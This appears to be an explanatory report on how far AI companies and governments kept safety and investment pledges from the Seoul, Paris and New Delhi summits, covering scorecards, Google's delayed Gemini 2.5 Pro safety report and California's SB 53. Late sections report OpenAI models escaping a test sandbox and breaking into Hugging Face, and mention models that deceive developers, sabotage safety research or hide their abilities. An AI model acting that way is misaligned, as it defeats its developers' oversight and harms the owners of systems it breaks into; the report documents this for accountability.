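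The other two initiatives came without a budget. France, the UN Environment Programme and the International Telecommunication Union started a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, which companies and other governments joined. A separate group of companies signed a Pledge for a Trustworthy AI in the World of Work, with promises on training, workers' privacy and the rights of the people who label data for AI systems. Outsiders can confirm little more than that a company signed this pledge unless it publishes evidence of compliance, such as its training budget or the terms on which it hires data labellers.

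The Paris statement also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use, and the International Energy Agency put one online in April 2025. This is one of the few Paris pledges that are clearly complete, possibly because it cost little and took two months.

### What can already be checked in New Delhi

Ten months after the New Delhi summit, the big investment pledges are still mostly unverifiable. If spending were even, Reliance would invest almost $16 billion a year to reach $110 billion in seven years, and Adani about $11 billion a year to reach $100 billion by 2035. Their accounts for the year to March 2027 will allow the first good comparison with actual spending. A low figure would be weak evidence that either company was breaking its pledge, because developers often spend the first years on land and permits and buy most of the chips later.

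Foreign companies made smaller or more specific announcements. According to *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism*, Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and OpenAI opened one in Mumbai. OpenAI also agreed to use Tata Consultancy Services' data centres, and Google committed to building an AI hub in the port city of Visakhapatnam. The offices are easy to confirm, but the Tata agreement will be harder to assess until one of the companies says how much capacity OpenAI is using. Google had already announced its hub in October 2025, with a budget of $15 billion over five years.

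The 13 developers that signed the New Delhi commitments have until the Geneva summit to publish their usage statistics, so none has missed the deadline. Some signatories, including Anthropic and OpenAI, were already publishing this kind of data. Anthropic has done so since February 2025 in its Economic Index, and in September 2025 OpenAI published a large study of how people use ChatGPT. These two can keep the pledge by continuing to publish. The pledge will matter more for signatories that have never released such data, and outsiders will be able to check in Geneva whether each developer has done so.

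The promise to evaluate models in more languages is harder to check. If a company publishes no results, outsiders can't tell whether it ran the evaluations.

### Why there is no overall delivery rate

Nobody can honestly calculate what share of the money announced in Paris has been delivered, because the sums are different kinds of promise. The €93 billion announced at the Choose France event in June 2026 was a similar mix. According to *Choose France 2026* (Nachez, 2026), €45 billion of it was a firm commitment from the Japanese investor SoftBank, while the rest combined maximum amounts subject to conditions with plans spread over several years. A delivery rate based only on the firm money would be about twice as high as one based on the full €93 billion.

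The sums also overlap. The Fouju campus is part of the UAE's share of the €109 billion. Its backers announced it again at Choose France in 2025 and announced its expansion in 2026. If one of the EU's gigafactories goes to France, its private investment could count toward both the French and European totals. The totals also change over time. If the Campus AI partners double their planned investment, the share they have delivered halves, even if work at Fouju is on schedule.

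Adding the sums would also hide progress on the smaller pledges. InvestAI, the French investments and Current AI total about €309 billion, so if Current AI gave away its entire endowment, the combined delivery rate would rise by little more than 0.1 percentage points.

France 2030, the government's investment programme, had committed 78% of its money by 31 March 2026 and paid out 50%, or €18.4 billion, according to the French government. The government can publish these percentages because it knows the total, signs the contracts and makes the payments. No one is in that position for the €109 billion, though the government could ask each investor once a year how much it had contracted and spent.

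Parliament and the state auditors have looked mainly at public policy. In a written question in July 2026, *Stratégie nationale pour l'intelligence artificielle*, National Assembly member Valentin contrasted the €109 billion with the auditors' finding that parts of the national AI strategy had barely been carried out. Valentin also complained that the post of national AI coordinator had been vacant for eight months, and asked for a target-by-target account of the strategy. That account would cover the government's own targets, not what Brookfield or the UAE had spent.

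The best official sources on the private projects are the ministry's stocktake and RTE's contracts. Independent groups now track the data centres too. The Shift Project published its survey of existing and planned sites, *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026), on 26 November. A week later, the association Data for Good published a map of European data centres, made with the journalists of Investigate Europe and the research group Hubblo. Loupia (2026) used the map in *Un seul data center girondin pèserait 92 % de la puissance du Sud-Ouest* to report on a planned 400 MW site near Bordeaux that would need as much electricity as 730,000 homes.

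These trackers measure power, water and location, which are harder to exaggerate than investment totals. Their figures aren't always directly comparable, because the ministry's 5.8 GW of secured power and The Shift Project's 21 GW of reservations measure different stages of a project. To find out how much of the €109 billion has turned into buildings, someone would have to match each investor's announcement to a site, remove duplicates, and check which sites have a permit, a grid connection and working machines.

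## How outside graders score the pledges, and what they found

Four outside groups have graded Anthropic on its safety pledges and practices since the Paris summit. It came first on three scorecards and second on the other, with marks of B-, 34%, C+ and 80%. The marks differ so much because the graders measured different things: whether a document exists, how firm and detailed it is, or how the company behaves overall. None could check directly whether Anthropic had followed its own framework.

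The scorecards cover companies only, not the governments that signed the summit declarations.

### The Midas Project's Seoul tracker

The Midas Project published its Seoul Commitment Tracker as the February 2025 deadline passed. The group graded the 16 original signatories on five components of the pledge. Ten of the 16 had publicly missed at least one component, according to the press release in Journal of Cyber Policy. Anthropic got the highest grade, a B-, and six companies got an F.

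Six companies must therefore have met every component, but none of them scored above a B-. The grades evidently reflect the quality of a framework as well as its coverage. The Midas Project criticised all the companies' thresholds, including those of OpenAI and Microsoft, as vague and incomplete.

The tracker is also stricter than a count of published documents. Nine of the 16 had a final framework by March 2025, so at least three of those nine missed a component or published late. ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, cited the tracker in its report on AI governance, but the tracker's creator advised readers not to take the grades too seriously and to treat them as one person's opinionated view.

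### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Researchers at SaferAI examined the frameworks in much more detail. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) applied 65 criteria to each of the twelve companies that had published a framework. They based the criteria on risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

The criteria fall into four areas, each worth a quarter of the total:

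- how a company identifies risks;
- how it decides what level of risk is acceptable and measures whether a model exceeds it;
- what safeguards it uses;
- who makes decisions and who checks them.

A company gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. It gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the subject, 25% for limited information and 75% for substantial detail. A promise that begins "we will" earns more than one that begins "we may consider".

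Anthropic came first with 34%, just ahead of OpenAI with 33%. G42 followed with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%.

Some of the individual marks are more informative than the totals. Anthropic got 100% for specifying how often it would test its models. No company got more than 10% for setting a measurable standard for its safeguards against misuse, such as a maximum share of attacks that may get past them. All twelve got 0% for promising to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference. (Anthropic's later agreement with METR, which denies the company a veto, goes some way towards filling that gap.)

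Stelling and colleagues accept that low marks may be natural in such a young field. To show that higher marks are possible, they took the best mark that any company achieved on each criterion and combined these into a single imaginary framework. It would score 54%, three times the median, a figure they call the peer ceiling. The ceiling is probably a little too high, because picking the best of twelve marks also picks up cases where the graders were too generous. It still shows that most companies could improve a lot by copying their competitors.

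The ceiling is highest for governance, at 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Companies can copy banks' risk committees and internal audits, so the researchers suggest the main problem is that few have done so. The ceiling is only 39% for deciding and measuring acceptable risk, where good methods may not exist yet.

### The Future of Life Institute's index

The July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (preparation for extreme risks from future AI), governance, and information sharing. Seven outside reviewers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, read the evidence on nine companies and gave letter grades in the domains they knew best. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains.

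No company scored above a C+. Anthropic got a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta a D+. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a D-, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. OpenAI got a C in the results table and a C+ in the text. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported OpenAI's grade as a C.

The table below compares these scores with those in two Future of Life Institute reports, *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* and *AI Safety Index Report* (December 2025). A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

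| Company | July 2025 | December 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 |

Anthropic dropped its general duty to pause in February 2026, between the last two editions, and its overall score fell by only 0.01. Reviewers noticed the change, and one wrote that the company's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". But frameworks are only one of six domains, so a full-letter drop in Anthropic's grade there would have lowered its overall score by just 0.17, and improvements in other domains could easily have offset that. The overall grade is therefore a poor guide to whether a company has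 weakened a particular promise.

Changes in the index may explain some of the movement. The July 2026 edition added two indicators on current harms, for major incidents and military use, and the panel gained a member. xAI received an F for current harms, partly because of reports that people had used its chatbot Grok to make sexual images of minors.

### The White House commitments

The fourth scorecard concerns an earlier set of promises. In July 2023, a few months before Bletchley, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to:

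- test their models by attacking them, which the industry calls red-teaming;
- share information about risks;
- protect model weights;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- watermark or label AI-generated audio and images;
- report publicly on what their models can do and where they fall short;
- do research on risks to society;
- use AI to help with society's greatest challenges.

Eight more companies signed in September 2023 and Apple signed in July 2024. Ten of the 16 also signed the Seoul commitments.

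*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage of the original text. A company got a point if its own public documents showed it had done what the passage described. The researchers stopped collecting evidence at the end of 2024 and did not use press reports or leaks.

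OpenAI came first with 25 points out of 30, or 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple was last with 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the others.

Companies did worst on protecting model weights, but the study gives their average score as 17% in its summary and 22.9% in its results. The data company Palantir accounts for the whole difference. The summary lists Palantir among the companies with no points for security, while the detailed score table gives it all three points. The mistake barely affects the general finding, but it changes Palantir's total from 37% to 47%.

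Wang and colleagues also mention a 2023 review from Cambridge, in which Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and others scored the safety policies that companies had written for Bletchley against the British government's recommendations. It was an early attempt to compare policies with a common standard, but the policies were too new for anyone to judge whether the companies followed them.

### Why Anthropic's marks differ

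| Scorecard | What earned a good mark | Anthropic's mark | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project, February 2025 | A good framework covering the components of the Seoul pledge | B- | First of 16 |
| Stelling and colleagues | Detailed and firm commitments in the May 2025 version of its policy | 34% | First of 12 |
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Good practice in six domains, in the opinion of experts | C+ | First of nine |
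| Wang and colleagues | Public evidence of 30 promised actions by the end of 2024 | 80% | Second of 16 |

Anthropic did well on security in one study and poorly in another because the two studies used different tests. Wang and colleagues checked whether the company had published evidence that it stored its model weights securely, had a programme to detect insider threats, and limited which staff could use the weights. It had evidence for two of the three, so it scored 67%. Stelling and colleagues checked whether Anthropic's framework described its security measures precisely and showed that they were sufficient. It scored 40% because it described its basic measures in detail but its stronger ones only in general terms.

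The graders' marks are closer when they assess similar things. Anthropic got all seven points for public reporting in the White House study, 77% from SaferAI for openness about test results, and a B+ from the Future of Life Institute for information sharing. SaferAI gave it a much lower overall score, 34%, because the criteria also cover matters that hardly any company has settled, such as how much risk it will accept.

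Anthropic also lost points in the White House study for reasons that have little to do with severe risk. It scored zero out of three for helping with society's greatest challenges, while OpenAI scored two. Both companies scored 11 out of 12 on the four commitments about red-teaming, sharing information, security and reporting flaws. OpenAI's first place is therefore weak evidence that it was the safer company.

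The graders also assessed different versions of Anthropic's policy. SaferAI's 34% is for version 2.2, which still contained the pause pledge, while the July 2026 index reflects the pledge's removal. SaferAI updated its ratings in July 2026, so the 34% is best read as a score for the old policy.

Some companies' ranks vary from one scorecard to the next, though Anthropic's hardly changes. SaferAI's researchers put Meta one point above Google DeepMind because Meta described specific ways a model could cause a catastrophe and made firmer promises to monitor its models after release. Google DeepMind had weakened its framework between versions, for example by replacing the names of three internal safety councils with "appropriate governance function". The Future of Life Institute's reviewers put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta overall, and slightly ahead even on frameworks, where they used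 SaferAI's indicators. By then both companies had revised their frameworks, and the reviewers could decide which indicators mattered most.

### How criteria and weights affect the results

Stelling and colleagues weight their four areas equally, which is reasonable, but other weightings would be too. A reader who thought governance was mostly paperwork could leave it out and average the other three. OpenAI would then score 33% and Anthropic 29%, reversing the top two places. G42 would fall from third place to fifth, behind Meta and Google DeepMind.

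The ranking in the White House study also depends on how the scores are combined. Google beats Microsoft on total points (77% to 73%), but Microsoft beats Google if each of the eight commitments counts equally (74% to 72%). Public reporting has seven indicators and protecting model weights has three, so counting points makes public reporting more than twice as important, although the White House had not said it was.

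Companies got four of the points for watermarking and related work on audio and images, even if they produced neither. Anthropic got all four, although Claude produced only text. Without those points, Anthropic would have 77% and OpenAI 81%. The researchers acknowledge that many companies met these indicators only because the indicators did not apply to them.

No company scored above a C+ in the July 2026 index, but without the existential safety domain, Anthropic would average about 2.9, a B-. The Future of Life Institute included this domain even though it says leading governance frameworks do not explicitly cover it. There is a good case for keeping the domain, since companies that say they are building superhuman AI should have a plan for controlling it. But a company can score badly there without breaking any summit pledge.

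The median also depends on which companies the graders include. SaferAI's covers only companies with a framework, so Cohere comes last with 8%, while Mistral, which published nothing, does not appear. Counting each of the six signatories that published nothing as 0% would lower the median from 18% to 13.5%. Leaving them out makes sense for a study of what frameworks contain, but it means that 18% overstates the typical score of the companies that signed at Seoul.

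The Future of Life Institute graded two signatories without a framework, Mistral and Z.ai. In the safety frameworks domain, Mistral got an F and Z.ai got a D-, with some credit for having a dedicated safety team. Companies without frameworks could also get some credit in this domain for signing safety commitments. It seems odd to reward a company for promising to publish a framework when it hasn't published one.

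### Judgement and the graders' own views

Even yes-or-no questions require a lot of judgement. In the White House study, two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed on 363 of 480 scores (75.6%), which they called substantial agreement. But the average company got about 53% of the points, and two people awarding points at random at that rate would agree about half the time. The researchers' agreement was therefore only about halfway between chance and perfect before they discussed their differences with the rest of the team.

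Vague promises caused most of the difficulty in scoring. For example, the companies had committed "generally" to protecting children. Meta got the point for this commitment because it worked with child-protection groups, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. To hold every company to the same standard, they gave credit for a helpful step even if the company also did something that worked against it.

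Stelling and colleagues had one researcher score each criterion and two others review all the marks. They admit that reasonable evaluators could disagree, particularly about whether a company deserves 25% or 50% on a criterion. The one-point difference between Anthropic and OpenAI is too small to mean much. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising OpenAI's mark from 25% to 50% on three of them would put it first.

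The July 2026 index relies even more on judgement. The reviewers had no fixed weights for the indicators within a domain, and their individual grades are confidential. If four reviewers gave a company a B and three gave it a D, the public would see only the average. Letter grades can also make small changes look larger than they are. OpenAI's score fell by 0.03 between December and July, which was enough to lower its grade from a C+ to a C.

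The graders have views and connections that could influence their choices. Stelling and colleagues disclose that SaferAI helped to write G42's framework, then ranked it third of twelve. G42 may have done well because SaferAI's advice was good, but SaferAI also knew what it would look for when grading. The researchers give another reason for caution about companies outside the leading group, which may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to carry them out.

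Some of the Future of Life Institute's indicators reflect its own campaign goals. One records whether a company has endorsed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely. Z.ai's chief executive signed it, but the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not. Another tracks how companies try to influence AI safety laws. A company that opposed the ban and thought a proposed law was badly written could lose marks for its opinions. These are only two of 37 indicators, though, and outside experts do the grading. The institute says it chose them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest.

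The best protection against bias is to publish the reasons for each mark. SaferAI's researchers published quotations and explanations for all 780 of their marks, and Wang and colleagues did the same for their 480, so a company can dispute a specific mark. The Future of Life Institute published its evidence and some of the reviewers' comments, but outsiders can't trace a C+ back to the individual judgements behind it.

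The scorecards are also less independent than they look. The Future of Life Institute graded safety frameworks using SaferAI's indicators and some of its evidence, which is partly why both ranked Anthropic first and OpenAI second in that area.

### What public documents leave out

A company that does careful work but publishes little will get low marks on all of these scorecards. The graders accept this. Stelling and colleagues say they chose practices that companies ought to document publicly. Wang and colleagues admit that the White House commitments mostly did not require companies to publish evidence, and that too much detail about security could help a thief. But they argue that at least one company had met each security indicator with public information, so others could probably disclose more without much danger.

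A harder objection is that a company's framework may be meant to help it develop better methods, rather than to let outsiders judge it. Flexible wording would then be sensible, because the science is changing. Stelling and colleagues conclude that current frameworks are better suited to this kind of internal learning than to holding a company to account. A low mark is therefore good evidence that outsiders can't rely on the framework, but weaker evidence that the company is careless.

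The opposite error is more worrying, because a company can get credit for promises it doesn't keep. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document where companies normally report them. xAI's draft framework also contained specific thresholds. In July 2025 Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, and in August xAI published a final framework without the thresholds. SaferAI's 16% score for xAI is based on the promises in the final text, so it doesn't reflect their removal.

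The Future of Life Institute tries to fill such gaps with a 35-question survey. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered it for the July 2026 index. One question was about how far companies had implemented their safety frameworks.

| Company | Its own answer | Status in the index |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented |
| Meta | Substantially implemented | Substantially implemented |
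| OpenAI | In progress | In progress |
| Google DeepMind | Fully implemented | In progress |
| xAI | No answer | In progress |
| Z.ai | No framework published | No framework published |

The indicator that the index describes as a measure of adherence to the Seoul commitments is based mostly on what companies said about themselves. Anthropic and Meta chose an answer meaning that "most" of their policies and safeguards were in operation. Both left blank the follow-up field for listing what they had not yet implemented and when they would finish, so readers can't tell whether the missing part was a minor procedure or an important safeguard.

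The index does not explain why it lists Google DeepMind's framework as in progress after the company said it was fully implemented, or where xAI's status came from. The institute may have had good reasons to doubt Google DeepMind's answer. If so, it should have published them and applied the same scepticism to Anthropic and Meta.

Self-assessments are also hard to compare between companies. OpenAI reported a lower level of implementation than Anthropic, Meta or Google DeepMind did, but it may have been stricter with itself. Nobody checked the answers, so a company that wanted to look good had reason to report a higher level.

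This probably had little effect on the final grades. The Seoul indicator is one of ten in the information sharing domain, so it would count for one-sixtieth of the total if reviewers weighted the indicators equally. But someone could quote "substantially implemented" as if it were an independent finding. The Future of Life Institute says it cannot verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful, which it calls a significant limitation.

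### Which level of follow-through each scorecard reaches

| Scorecard | Existence | Adequacy | Adherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midas Project | Yes | Yes, judged against the Seoul pledge | Only where public evidence happened to exist |
| Cambridge review, 2023 | Yes | Partly, judged against British recommendations | No |
| Stelling and colleagues | Yes, as a condition for inclusion | Partly: detail and firmness, not quality | No |
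| Future of Life Institute | Yes | Yes, in the reviewers' judgement | A little: some evidence of conduct, but companies' own word on implementation |
| Wang and colleagues | Yes, for promised actions | Very little | Partly, for the White House commitments only |

The Midas Project's tracker is the best of these for judging whether companies delivered what they promised at Seoul, because it started from that pledge. SaferAI's study is better for finding what is missing from a framework. But it does not fully test whether a framework is adequate, because a company could get a good mark for a clearly defined threshold that was far too high to prevent a disaster.

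Wang and colleagues come closer to measuring conduct, since they looked for actions as well as policies. But some of the actions they counted were only documents. OpenAI and Anthropic got a point for sharing information with the government because they had signed agreements with the American safety institute. Those agreements allow the companies to share information, but the point does not show how much they shared.

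The July 2026 index has the widest range of evidence about companies' conduct, including which tests they had run and how they had responded to incidents. Its reviewers found that no company had run controlled trials on people to measure how much its flagship model would help them cause harm. This finding is useful for judging safety, but it shows a breach only if the company's framework required such a trial.

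The most revealing survey answers were about specific events. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that its staff were already using a model widely inside the company before outsiders had finished testing it. A future survey could ask every company for the dates when it finished the tests its framework required, began using the model internally, and released it. Embedded assessors could check those dates much more easily than they could judge whether a framework was "substantially implemented".

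## What happens when a company falls short

Companies that fell short of the Seoul commitments have mostly faced criticism, which has prompted explanations and late documents. No company has visibly lost money or business over a broken summit pledge. Since January 2026, California has been able to fine the largest developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, but it has not publicly done so. The state sued OpenAI under older laws in November 2026 over safeguards the company had promised.

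In the Seoul text, as archived by AGORA, companies promise to explain any change of approach and to report on how they carry out the commitments. The text contains no penalty for companies that fall short, no complaints procedure and no way to expel a signatory. The UK Government's page for the commitments records companies joining, but none leaving. Mistral and Zhipu can therefore still call themselves signatories, although neither has published a framework.

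### Google's release of Gemini 2.5 Pro

The best-documented dispute over a Seoul promise began on 25 March 2025, when Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, its usual safety report. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". A week later, Nolan and Kahn (2025) pointed out in *Google’s latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that there was still no report. Google did not answer when they asked whether the British or American institute had tested the model.

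On 3 April, Tulsee Doshi, Google's head of product for Gemini, explained the delay by saying that the release was "experimental" and that Google would publish a model card when it launched the production version. But days earlier the company had offered the model to all of its free users, who number in the hundreds of millions, according to TIME.

Google published a first model card on 16 April, 22 days after the release, with only a brief section on safety. On 28 April it added a 17-page document with detailed results, which showed "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking. The document mentioned outside testers without naming them.

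Four months later, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties signed an open letter accusing Google of "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". PauseAI, a campaign group, published it on 29 August. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, they asked Google to:

- treat a model as deployed once the public can use it;
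- publish safety reports on a set timetable;
- name the government agencies and other outsiders that tested each model, and say when they did so.

Google replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those made at Seoul, and that the UK AI Security Institute had been among the testers. It told TIME that Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis had also tested the model. But it said it had given the British institute the model only after releasing it. These answers partly met the third request, though only for this model. As reported, Google did not accept the letter's definition of deployment or commit to a timetable for future reports.

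PauseAI's *Google's violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments* argues that Google violated the spirit of paragraph I, on assessing risks before deployment, and explicitly violated paragraph VIII, on explaining how outsiders are involved. The charge under paragraph I is weak. Google says it tested the model before release, and the paragraph requires companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate" and sets no deadline for publishing anything.

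The charge under paragraph VIII is stronger. For five months, the most Google said publicly about outsiders' role in assessing this model was that some had helped. Google could reply that the paragraph doesn't require a separate explanation for each model or the names of the outsiders involved. That is a fair reading of the wording, but it would make the paragraph almost useless to anyone who wants to know how far to trust a particular model.

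Google had made a clearer promise to the White House in 2023, when it agreed to publish reports for all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art. Nolan and Kahn thought Gemini 2.5 Pro almost certainly qualified. Google eventually published the report, so this dispute too is about lateness, but a safety report is much less useful after people have already been using the model for a month.

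The criticism led Google to disclose when the British institute had received the model, something it had previously refused to discuss. The company faced few other consequences, and its rivals had done similar things. OpenAI published the safety report for its Deep Research tool 22 days after launch. It published none for GPT-4.1, which it said was "not a frontier model", an argument that would also exempt the product from the Seoul commitments.

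### Politicians, investors and customers

A letter from 60 parliamentarians carries more weight if a law might follow. During the 2024 election campaign Peter Kyle, later the technology secretary, said he would "require" leading AI companies to share their safety tests. By the time of the Google letter, the government had reportedly delayed its plans to regulate AI while it sought to align with the Trump administration. Joseph Miller, who directs PauseAI's British branch, told TIME that "voluntary commitments are just not working" and called for regulation.

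Investors have a reason to care about safety promises, because broken ones can lead to lawsuits. When Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public in September 2026, it warned in its prospectus of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The warning concerned harm its products might cause, not its summit pledges. It shows that the company expects courts to matter, but it is little evidence of whether investors would punish the company for missing a pledge.

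There is even less sign of pressure from customers. Governments are among the largest potential buyers and could require companies to follow a framework as a condition of a contract. Instead, they have kept working with companies whose conduct they criticise. In October 2026, three months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the British government announced a biosecurity laboratory that would use credits from OpenAI and Anthropic.

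### How law made part of the pledge enforceable

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It makes compulsory much of what companies had promised voluntarily at Seoul. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large developer must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it and review it at least once a year;
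- publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days;
- publish a report no later than the release of each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and how far outsiders were involved;
- report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days;
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about its compliance.

Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation depending on its severity. A company counts as large only if its annual revenue is more than $500 million, so one maximum fine would be less than 0.2% of any large company's annual revenue. A company that broke several rules, or broke one repeatedly, could owe much more.

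The third duty addresses what Google did in March 2025. If SB 53 had been in force and had covered Gemini 2.5 Pro, Google would have had to publish its summaries by the day of release. Google might have argued that its experimental release was exempt as a model shared primarily for development or evaluation, but that would have been hard to maintain for a product available to hundreds of millions of people.

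SB 53 does not make the pause pledge that companies made in Seoul in 2024 legally binding. A company has to pause only if its own current framework requires it to, and it can remove that requirement as long as it publishes a justification within 30 days.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) describes this design as trusting companies to choose suitable practices and giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) supports the approach, arguing that AI changes too quickly for detailed rules to keep up.

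Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025. Her office announced that developers would have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and face fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so nobody has had to comply with it yet.

The European Union has combined a voluntary code with a binding law. Meta refused to sign the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but the duties behind the code come from the EU's AI Act (2024), which applies to Meta anyway. Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, far more than a single Californian fine.

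The EU's rules require less publication than the Seoul commitments do. A company that signs the code must give its framework to the Commission's AI Office, but it has to publish only a summary, and only if this is necessary to deal with the risks. A developer could therefore comply with European law and still break its Seoul promise.

| Law | Main duty | Largest fine | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
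| California, SB 53 | Publish a framework and comply with it | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Publish safety protocols and report incidents | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act, with the Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |

### The first alleged violations

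xAI may have broken its own safety framework in a way that SB 53 now forbids. In August 2025 the company published its safety policy, then released a coding model, Grok Code Fast 1, that violated it, according to Drew in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. AI Lab Watch, which tracks the practices of leading developers, noticed the problem. California could not have fined xAI for it, because SB 53 did not take effect until the following January.

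The first public allegation under the law came in February 2026 and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model OpenAI had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, which had graded companies on the Seoul pledge a year earlier, said OpenAI's framework required special safeguards at that level against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. It said OpenAI did not appear to have put those safeguards in place before releasing the model.

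OpenAI was "confident" that it had complied. It called the wording of its own framework "ambiguous", according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). It said it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not, although it admitted that it had no definitive test for this and relied on indirect ones. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which campaigns for AI safety laws, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

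OpenAI could have avoided most of this dispute by rewriting the clause, publishing its reasons within 30 days and releasing the model under the new version, as SB 53 allowed. Instead, it clarified the clause in the safety report that accompanied the model. If a company may decide what its framework means once the framework becomes inconvenient, the duty to comply with it does little to constrain the company. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public case under SB 53 appears to have followed.

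In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, but California said the incident fell below the reporting threshold in its AI safety law, according to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. The law requires developers to report any incident that causes death, injury or a catastrophe. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not happen in a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

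KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law's exemption for tests covered what OpenAI was doing. This is debatable, since OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking, not to see whether the models would escape. In July, the law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, told KQED that he still thought the law was strong. By September, he was saying that California should have kept the original draft.

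On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance law. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It alleges that these assurances were misleading because the company ignored or missed signs that its models had escaped and did not follow its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these allegations.

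Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the suit seeks $2,500 for each proven violation by each of the two named defendants, along with court orders and the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations. At that rate, one defendant would owe $1 million for 400 violations. The total would depend heavily on how the court counted violations, for instance by misleading statement or by person misled. The court orders could matter more than the money, because they could require OpenAI to provide the safeguards it had described.

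If California wins, companies will have reason to take all their public promises about safety more seriously, including those made at summits. The state would only need to show that a company had misled people about what it was doing, not that its pledge was binding. But a cautious legal department would probably respond first by having the company make fewer specific claims.

### Which signatories the laws miss

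SB 53's main duties apply only to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year, counting affiliated companies. Inflection, Magic and 01.AI are very probably too small. Samsung and IBM have more than enough revenue, but have no duties under the law unless they train a model that large.

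A smaller company that trains such a model must still publish basic information about it and report incidents. But the clause that sets the fines covers only large developers, so it sets no penalty for a smaller company that fails to do either.

The law therefore puts the most pressure on companies that had already done what they promised. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all had frameworks before the law took effect. Six Seoul signatories appear to have published nothing. Five of them are based outside the United States, and most are small compared with the leading developers, so California's law probably has little effect on them.

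The EU's AI Act applies more broadly, with no minimum revenue for these duties. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure. The Act covers Mistral and any Chinese or Emirati developer that offers such a model in Europe, though it would be difficult to collect a fine from a company with no European office.

California's legislators spared smaller companies, but acknowledged that those companies' models might pose catastrophic risks in future. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027 whether to update the definitions. Bonta and a state senator have also proposed a stronger law with "speed limits" on AI development, according to CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails*.

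### The new pledges of autumn 2026

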